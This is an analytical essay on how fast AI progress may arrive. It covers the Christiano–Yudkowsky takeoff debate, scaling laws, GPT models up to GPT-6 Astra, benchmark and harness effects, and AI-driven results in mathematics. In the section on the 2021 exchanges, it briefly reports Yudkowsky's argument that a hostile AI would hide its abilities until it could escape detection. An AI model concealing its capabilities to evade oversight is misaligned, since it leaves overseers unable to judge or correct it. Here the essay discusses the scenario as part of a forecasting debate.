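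*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Even if progress has no jumps, it gives about a 15% chance that this takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than five. Part of the reasoning is that human brains are only about three times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do 20% of human tasks even if evolution had optimised them for it. The step from partial to full automation might be similarly small. On this reasoning, human evolution is evidence that progress could be fast without a break in the trend.

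Christiano's version of gradual takeoff is also very fast by ordinary standards. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently grows roughly 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which no large economy has ever sustained. Ngo reasonably suggests that it would be more useful to call both positions fast and compare them with the mainstream view.

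Christiano argues that a slower takeoff means AI transforms the world sooner, because weaker systems have large effects before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky calls this framing misleading because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. The effects of weaker systems would come earlier relative to superintelligence, but they might still come at a later date.

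### The exchanges of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a point-by-point response to Christiano's essay, and the two then debated. Christiano's central claim is that someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. Yudkowsky agrees that there will be some kind of forerunner but denies that it must have a proportionate effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these weren't planes that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in computer Go.

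Christiano replies that AlphaGo was a sudden advance because too few people had been working on the problem to make the smaller improvements that would have come before it. He expects far fewer such surprises once investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether economic statistics would give any warning. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and bureaucracy would keep useful AI out of much of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, would hardly help, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. An AI system with hostile aims would also have reason to hide its abilities until it was confident of escaping detection, so its behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability to deceive improved smoothly. Yudkowsky therefore expects economic growth to stay near its usual rate until a catastrophe,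 while Christiano expects it to speed up visibly first.

This makes it hard to find evidence that both would accept. Christiano was willing to make predictions about revenue, jobs or scores on any test that people already track, and a one-year doubling of output without an earlier four-year doubling would prove him wrong. Yudkowsky gave more weight to past surprises, including AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 and human evolution, than to smooth trends. Alexander observes that the worlds they predict look the same until the catastrophe. They did eventually agree to bet on the date by which AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad.

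Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less than the tone of their debate suggests. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave his prediction about doubling times a 69% chance of being right, about 4% lower than before the debate. In a small survey that scored opinions from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median moved from 5 to 7.

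Events since 2021 support Christiano on one important point. Companies now sell AI systems that are general but weaker than people at many things, so AI has had a useful intermediate stage that chimpanzees never provided. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, saying that such systems might "hang around for a few years" without making human-like generality any less possible. These systems are evidence against the idea that AI would be nearly useless until the final step, but they are much weaker evidence about how steep that step will be.

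### Human evolution on the five tests

Human evolution shows that a modest change to a less general mind can produce a much more general one, even when nothing selects for most of the resulting abilities. This is a good reason to take the possibility of a similar jump in AI seriously, but it is weak evidence that one is likely, because it is a single case and AI developers, unlike natural selection, are aiming for general usefulness.

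It is unclear whether the human brain meets the new-principle test. It has the same kinds of cells as a chimpanzee's, but more of them, so in Henderson and Clark's terms it could be anything from an improvement to a new architecture. Language is a stronger candidate for a new principle, because it lets knowledge build up outside any one brain.

Humans' control over their environment jumped above the earlier trend, at least on the scale of evolutionary time, but their brain size did not. Nobody alive during the seven million years of human evolution would have noticed a jump.

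The test of displaced skills concerns firms and workers, so it doesn't apply to the evolution of human intelligence. Human intelligence easily passes the breadth test because people use it for everything they do.

Humans pass the rate-of-progress test more clearly than any of the earlier cases. People went from the first farms to computers in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time in evolutionary terms. Some writers argue that evolution produced human minds that gained abilities much faster than evolution could add them, and that AI training will likewise produce something that improves much faster than training improves it. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* summarises this argument and rejects it. The human speed-up was so large partly because genetic change is extremely slow, whereas AI would be taking over from human researchers, who are already much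 faster than genes.

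## Large language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-6

The development of OpenAI's GPT models is well documented because the company has published test scores for each version and sold most of them. A GPT, or "generative pre-trained transformer", is a *large language model*, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). If Greg Brockman is right that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, then AGI is the newest version of a product that people were already paying for. Other researchers think nobody will reach AGI by improving this product.

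### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion *parameters*, the internal settings that training adjusts. GPT-2 had a nearly identical design but less than a hundredth as many parameters. Earlier language programs mostly did one job each, whereas GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or write simple code if the user gave it a few examples first.

In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) treats pre-trained models such as GPT-3 as the latest of several breaks in the history of AI. Expert systems followed rules that specialists had dictated. Machine learning found the rules in data, but people first had to describe the data, for example by marking "inflammation" on a scan. Deep learning could work from raw images, sound and text, but a program that predicted pneumonia at one hospital might not work at another. Pre-trained models could do jobs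 that nobody had trained them for, which in Dhar's view turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology.

If Dhar is right, OpenAI completed a paradigm shift largely by enlarging an existing model. That fits poorly with Dosi's account, in which engineers who do more of the same are working *within* a paradigm.

OpenAI had good reason to expect a larger model to be better. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at the company found in 2020 that a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training text and its computing power grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

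loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can perfectly predict what a writer will put next.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes. Hoffmann's team got 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28, with E at 1.69.

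The last column of this table converts the loss into a number of equally likely options for the next token. A loss of 2.00 represents the same uncertainty as a random choice among 7.4 tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 6.9 |
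| Ten times Chinchilla on both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla on both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 5.8 |
| The limit, E | – | – | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Other researchers later corrected the constants, so the table shows the shape of the curve more reliably than the exact values. Making both the model and the text ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing power and removes roughly half of the avoidable loss, and the next hundredfold increase removes roughly half of what is left. The formula has no sudden change at any particular size, so people who rely on it expect smooth progress. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

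Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted progress very well over a limited range but that simple versions sometimes break down. METR has calculated that OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than the standard laws would predict. The laws also cover only prediction loss, so they can't be used to work out what level of loss would let a model draft a contract.

### ChatGPT: a small technical step with a huge effect

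Developers could build on GPT-3 from 2020, and about 300 applications used it by March 2021, but most of the public had still never tried a language model. GPT-3 was good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Someone who typed a question might get a list of further questions, because questions often come in lists.

OpenAI's remedy was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which Long Ouyang and colleagues described in an early 2022 paper on a model called InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. People preferred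 the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI applied this method to a newer model, added conversations to the training material, and put the result on a free web page in November 2022. LeCun, then at Meta, remarked a few weeks later that the underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. He was right about the techniques, but that told him little about how many people would use it:

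| Date | Users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million in total, after five days |
| January 2023 | About 100 million a month (an estimate by the bank UBS) |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week |
| October 2025 | More than 800 million a week |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion a week (OpenAI's figure for all its users) |

In Henderson and Clark's terms, ChatGPT kept the core component and changed its link to the user. The portable fan was the same kind of innovation. ChatGPT also followed instructions often enough to be useful to people who would never have learned to prompt GPT-3.

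### GPT-5: a large gain that felt small

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had almost the opposite reception. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" (Marcus 2025, *GPT-5*). Many users were disappointed too, and some demanded the return of an older model whose manner they preferred.

Yet GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 got fewer than 40% right and GPT-5 more than 85%. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. At GPT-5's release, METR put this at about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. That 27-fold increase is nearly five doublings in 29 months, close to METR's long-run trend of one doubling about every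 seven months.

Few people experienced the whole gain at once. OpenAI had released several models in between, including o3 in April 2025, which could already manage tasks of about an hour and a half. Anyone who had used o3 saw only a modest improvement, but most people hadn't used it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly after the launch that fewer than 1% of free users had been using such "reasoning" models on a given day, and that the figure had since risen to 7%.

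The disappointment was therefore poor evidence that progress had stalled. Frequent releases can divide a large advance into steps that each look incremental, much as yearly chip improvements did. The research group Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so the model did not show what further scaling could achieve.

### GPT-6 and the claim of AGI

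OpenAI returned to scaling with GPT-6 Astra. The company trained it on more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas, in its largest training run so far, according to Fried. How big an advance it made depends on the test. These scores come from the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and compare it with the company's previous best model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing printed string quartets (out of 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
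| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench, professional tasks | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| BrowseComp, finding obscure facts online | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| LifeSciBench, biology | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Some tests were so nearly solved that no model could have scored much higher on them. That doesn't explain the biology result or the combined score, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 65.7. A buyer who looked only at the combined score would have thought Astra was a trivial update.

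The most dramatic result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.43%. OpenAI's page lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%.

That comparison is misleading, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. Sol's score came from the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra's came from one that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still far above Sol's score, but the best earlier system was a rival, Claude Opus 5, which OpenAI's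 table lists at 30.2%, so Astra's lead over it was smaller.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that changing only the harness raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0% at the lowest setting that uses reasoning. Much of what looks like a large improvement in a model can come from how engineers connect it to everything else, as it did with ChatGPT.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had also expected people to remain better at learning from few attempts. It had recorded how many actions about 500 members of the public needed. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

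Brockman told reporters that if people looked back in a couple of years and asked when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying "I think we're there". Horne (2026) points out in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes Brockman more cautiously, as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman seems to be describing a gradual change, even though he calls the result the AGI era, because he expects people to identify the date only in hindsight.

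Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras dismissed such statements as marketing to attract investors. Both critics have a point about motives, but a financial motive doesn't make the claim false.

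ARC Prize's judgment carries more weight, because it designed the test and praised the result. It called Astra a "step-function change" in capability but did not claim that the model was AGI. It had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that sceptics keep raising the standard for AGI and that several of the ten abilities Marcus now asks for look more like superintelligence, which is a fair criticism of his list. If AGI means matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, there is a respectable case that Astra qualifies, but scores on selected tests can't show that it does so on most tasks.

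### How smooth gains produce sudden success

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the chance of getting each step right is *p*. Then

chance of finishing the task = *p*²⁰

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Length of task with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

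Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% turns a system that nearly always fails at the whole task into one that usually succeeds, even though the gain looks small on a chart of single steps. In the right-hand column, cutting the error rate to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long. If the error rate halved every seven months, task length would double in the same period, which is about the pace METR found.

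Real tasks leave more room for error, because people and AI systems can notice and correct mistakes. But correction can itself produce a sudden gain. If a model that gets 90% of steps right learns to catch half its errors before they affect the result, its effective reliability rises to 95% and its chance of finishing triples. A similar effect may help explain the ARC-AGI-3 results, since a harness that preserves earlier reasoning makes the model less likely to lose track of what it has worked out.

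The same arithmetic is central to a dispute over *emergent abilities*. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues gave this name to abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Adding three-digit numbers is a typical example. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters was right less than 10% of the time, while the full model was right about 80%. Wei's team argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

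Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disagreed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so steady improvement on single digits looks like a leap. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise in arithmetic scores became smooth. Over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence in a large collection of tests occurred under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They could also make abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition systems by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

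This convincingly explains many cases, though probably not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that models do no better than guessing on some tasks until their loss falls below a certain point, even when the scoring allows partial credit.

Calling sudden gains a "mirage" is also a little unfair to users, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. An accountant, for example, has no use for a total with one wrong digit. Both sides can be right, because progress may be smooth in the quantity researchers measure and sudden in the one customers care about. Similarly, the range of aircraft grew gradually until one could fly across the Atlantic.

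### Many small changes or a few large ones?

The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 came partly from more computing power and partly from methods that achieve the same performance with less of it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on chips grows about 2.5-fold, and better methods make training about three times as efficient. Multiplying the three gives roughly 11, which they round down to a tenfold annual increase in *effective* computing power.

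Genewein and colleagues write that the gains in efficiency came mostly from many incremental changes. If so, AI would closely resemble the computer chip. But more recent experiments suggest that the gains came mostly from a few breakthroughs.

The figure of three times a year rests partly on *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results from language models dating from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the loss formula that included the year. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The largest single advance they identified was the *transformer*, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that every GPT uses. They judged it equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress,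 so most of the progress over the period came from other advances.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate, based on Ho's work, that training had become 22,000 times more efficient over the period. They then removed the main innovations from small modern models to measure how much efficiency each had added. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others in the published literature accounted for less than another tenfold. The combined gain is less than 100-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

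They found much of the rest by comparing designs at several sizes. Before the transformer, leading language models often used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and has to carry forward whatever it will need later. A transformer compares every token directly with the others. Dhar illustrates the advantage with two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was wet" or "because it was tired". The model has to connect "it" to the road in the first sentence and to the chicken in the second.

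The transformer's advantage grew with computing power. For example, if a new design were twice as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubled with every tenfold increase in computing power, it would be 128 times as efficient in a model trained with a million times as much computing power. Ho's method assumed that an innovation helps small and large models by the same factor. After dropping that assumption, Gundlach's team could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

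Nobody has trained an LSTM on the scale of a leading 2023 model, so this figure depends on extrapolating from much smaller ones. Still, the case for a few large changes looks stronger for the years up to 2023, because Gundlach's team measured the effect of individual changes, while Ho's team inferred progress from results that combined them. The two studies agree more closely on total progress at the largest scale than on its sources. Neither covers the training methods behind the reasoning models that followed.

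The finding also suggests that a revolutionary innovation can be hard to recognise when it appears. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer was about translation, and it reported an improvement of about two points on a 100-point scale. A researcher at the time could reasonably have considered it incremental progress. The design's full advantage became clear only after companies had spent far more on computing power.

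### Does AGI need a new paradigm?

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. He left Meta to found AMI Labs and raised a reported $1 billion for it (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). The company is building *world models*, which learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions.

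IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) is a Chinese account of a talk Yann LeCun gave in Seoul in October. He argued that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that can do a new task without training. LeCun thinks predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, whereas most of what happens in the world is much less predictable.

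His examples are mainly about physical skill, and a definition of AGI based on cognitive tasks doesn't require a machine to drive. His more basic objection is that language models need far too much experience to learn anything. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against that, although a game with fixed rules is very different from driving on a city street.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Gary Marcus argued that about half a trillion dollars had gone into the idea that scaling alone would produce AGI, and that the idea had failed. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he described language models as preparation for a later technology that might deliver the promised revolution. He wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

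This argument is older than ChatGPT. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that newer models no longer made most of the errors on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that correct answers had become more likely but that the underlying problem remained.

Astra makes their disagreement harder to settle. While playing ARC-AGI-3, it invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game. Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), called this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had long argued for symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was or how the system worked. If he is right about the symbols, the product he said would not lead to AGI may contain part of the paradigm he wanted.

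In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), Herbert Roitblat argues more broadly that AGI will need new inventions. He says people choose a model's problems, design, training data and measure of success, leaving the model only the routine work of adjusting parameters. He thinks such a model can't solve *insight problems*, which require a new way of seeing the question. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. Testing arrangements could take a very long time, but it can't be done, because every domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour. Roitblat's claim that models could only repeat known insights looks much weaker after 2026, when AI solved many open problems in mathematics. His point that people still set most of the problems still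 holds, at least for definitions of AGI that require autonomy.

Alexander's reply, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is that AGI could be close even if it does need a new paradigm. He uses *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. It can be written as

chance of a new paradigm within *t* years = *t* / (*T* + *t*)

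The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies now have the computing power.

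The calculation is a useful reply to anyone who assumes that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it must be decades away. It doesn't support much more than that, because the result depends heavily on which past advance one counts from, and AGI might need two new paradigms, or one much harder to find than the last.

Alexander also expects a new paradigm to take over where language models stop improving and to continue at the same rate. Gundlach's results give a reason to doubt that the rate would stay the same, because the transformer gained more than the LSTM from every increase in computing power. If another design had the same kind of advantage, and companies could immediately train it on the hardware they already own, performance might jump. Alexander expects a short delay because computing power is abundant, but that abundance also makes a smooth transition less certain. But researchers would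 first try the design in small experiments, where its advantage might look unimpressive, and they could take years to see its value.

Genewein and colleagues divide possible advances into *evolutions* of the current paradigm and *paradigm shifts*. Evolutions are improvements that large research communities are already pursuing with leading models, such as longer memory or the ability to keep learning after training. Paradigm shifts are more drastic changes, such as completely new architectures or hardware modelled on the brain's neurons, and are nearly impossible to forecast. They report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are insufficient for human-level AGI, and they think some of the evolutions will be necessary, though they don't say that a paradigm shift will be.

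The line between a paradigm shift and an extension of current systems is not always clear. Explicit world models have been described as a possible paradigm shift, and internal world models as a way of extending current systems. LeCun's project could count as either, depending on whether engineers build the world model separately or training produces it inside a language model. For someone trying to predict what AGI will do, the label matters less than whether progress slows before AI systems gain the abilities they lack.

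### Language models on the five tests

The transformer passes the new-principle test, and pre-training on general text arguably does too. The products from GPT-3 to GPT-6 mostly do not, because OpenAI kept both and added new kinds of training. Astra could be an exception, but OpenAI has published too little about how it works for outsiders to judge.

GPT-5 was about on trend on METR's measure, so it doesn't count as a jump. Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 was huge, but the test is too new to have a trend, so the gain can't be converted into years of progress, and the combined index hardly moved. ChatGPT's clearest jump was in its number of users, which measures adoption rather than performance.

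These models displaced the skills of many AI specialists. Researchers had spent careers writing grammar rules or building separate programs for translation and summarising, and one general model now does most of that work. Skill in training large neural networks became much more valuable.

Language models pass the breadth test more easily than any earlier product, because one model can write code, transcribe music and review a contract.

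It is harder to judge whether these models have changed the rate of progress. According to Fried, other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. That is a modest form of recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't by itself show that progress has become faster.

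## AI in mathematics, 2025 and 2026

GPT-6 Astra's most dramatic score came on a test too new to have a trend. A jump in mathematics is easier to measure, because mathematicians have kept lists of famous open problems for over a century. Mathematics was also the subject of the bet Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually made after their debate about takeoff.

### The olympiad wager

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

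In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with each system solving five of the six problems. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano conceded the bet, though he was right about the hardest problem, the sixth, which neither system solved.

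Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed to treat the result as modest evidence. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned log₂(16/8), or one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, though by somewhat less if the hardest problems remained unsolved.

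As Christiano pointed out at the time, the bet was a poor test of forecasting from trends because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Little money had gone into theorem proving, so a surprise there didn't contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. The bet mostly showed that two well-informed people who had spent a few hours on the question were both too pessimistic about AI. Early traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, did better, putting the chance at 58% before one sceptic bet it down to 40%. Forecasters had more to go on by July 2024, when an AI system reached the silver-medal standard.

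### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measures progress on open problems, which, unlike olympiad problems, had no known solutions. It ranks them by how often research papers mention them and takes the top 100. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of these in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

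Brute search for counterexamples doesn't explain the wave of AI results. A fast computer can sometimes disprove a general claim by searching for a single counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But in the post's analysis of the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, so the result depends on what counts as the earlier rate. If 32 problems is more than the total for 1992–2025, that total was at most 31 in 34 years, or about 0.91 a year.

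| Earlier rate | Problems a year | Progress in six months | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for 1992–2025 | At most 0.91 | At least 35 years | At least 34.6 years |
| Best single year | 4 | 8 years | 7.5 years |

The average is a better guide to the trend than the record year, which is unusual by definition. Measured against the average, the jump is far larger than AlexNet's three to six years. It would reach the hundred years that AI Impacts requires of a "large" jump only if mathematicians had resolved ten or fewer of the problems between 1992 and 2025. Extending the recent period from six months to twelve would shrink the jump by only half a year, even if nobody had resolved any of the problems in the extra months.

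The choice of list matters more. Papers often mention problems that people have long failed to solve, so a list based on mentions could show little human progress and make the AI results look larger by comparison. Closely related problems can also inflate the count, because one proof may settle several of them.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using a statistical model to combine language models' judgments of pairs of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that a single OpenAI release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500. But the list doesn't record how many such problems people used to solve each year, so it can't show how far the release exceeded the earlier trend.

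Any of these lists could soon run short of unsolved problems. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 on djbinder's list would last just over a year, though they may well be harder. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) worries that AI is using up good open problems faster than people can replace them, and compares this to a country beside an ocean that is short of drinking water. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but people would learn nothing from solving most of these.

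### Seven hundred papers in a day

The largest single contribution to the wave came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

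OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 problems cost OpenAI about $1,000 to $11,000, much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

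One of the papers concerned *Hilbert's tenth problem* for fractions. Some equations, such as y² = x³ − 2, have an easy solution (x = 3 and y = 5), but others are much harder to solve. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The new 62-page proof extends this result to fractions. Earlier attempts stalled because they needed a particular kind of definition of the whole numbers in terms of fractions, which nobody could find. The model's proof does not need it, but relies on two other new results from the same release.

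### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year came six weeks later and concerned the *Riemann hypothesis*. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip where one coordinate, the "real part", runs from 0 to 1. Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the centre line, at ½. Before October 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the strip's edges, which narrow farther up the strip.

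OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none have a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof ruled out a quarter of the strip. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's Claude models.

The two results can be compared by how accurately they let mathematicians estimate the number of primes below *x*. Ignoring some slowly growing factors, the error is at most

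*x*^(7/8) after October, and *x*^(1/2) after November

If *x* is 10²⁴, the first bound is 10²¹ and the second is 10¹², a billion times smaller. The years-of-progress measure doesn't work here. Before October, nobody had excluded a strip of any fixed positive width, so no number of years at the old rate would have produced either result.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check the next day, including one by a second, independently written program. Within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it to about 76,000 lines, and that version passed too.

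Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also been using AI to write an account that people can follow. His November 22 draft ran to 265 pages and still left thirteen steps unproved. So mathematicians knew the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a readable explanation of why.

### A new kind of system, or a threshold?

The public evidence mostly suggests that these results came from a general system that had been improving for some time. Outsiders can't rule out a new kind of AI, because OpenAI has said little about the model behind the October papers beyond calling it an internal frontier model.

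According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI attributed its olympiad medal to general-purpose techniques rather than a model built for the contest. Google DeepMind reached the same standard that month with a somewhat different method. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on AI's progress to tests with problems that take longer to solve. A strong human needs about 0.1 minutes per problem on the first test he lists, 1 and 10 minutes on the next two, and 100 minutes on the olympiad. Two more tenfold increases would reach 10,000 minutes, or about a month of full-time work. Many research problems should start to come within reach along the way.

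The number of published results also grew in stages. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten more results in August, and the 372 followed in October.

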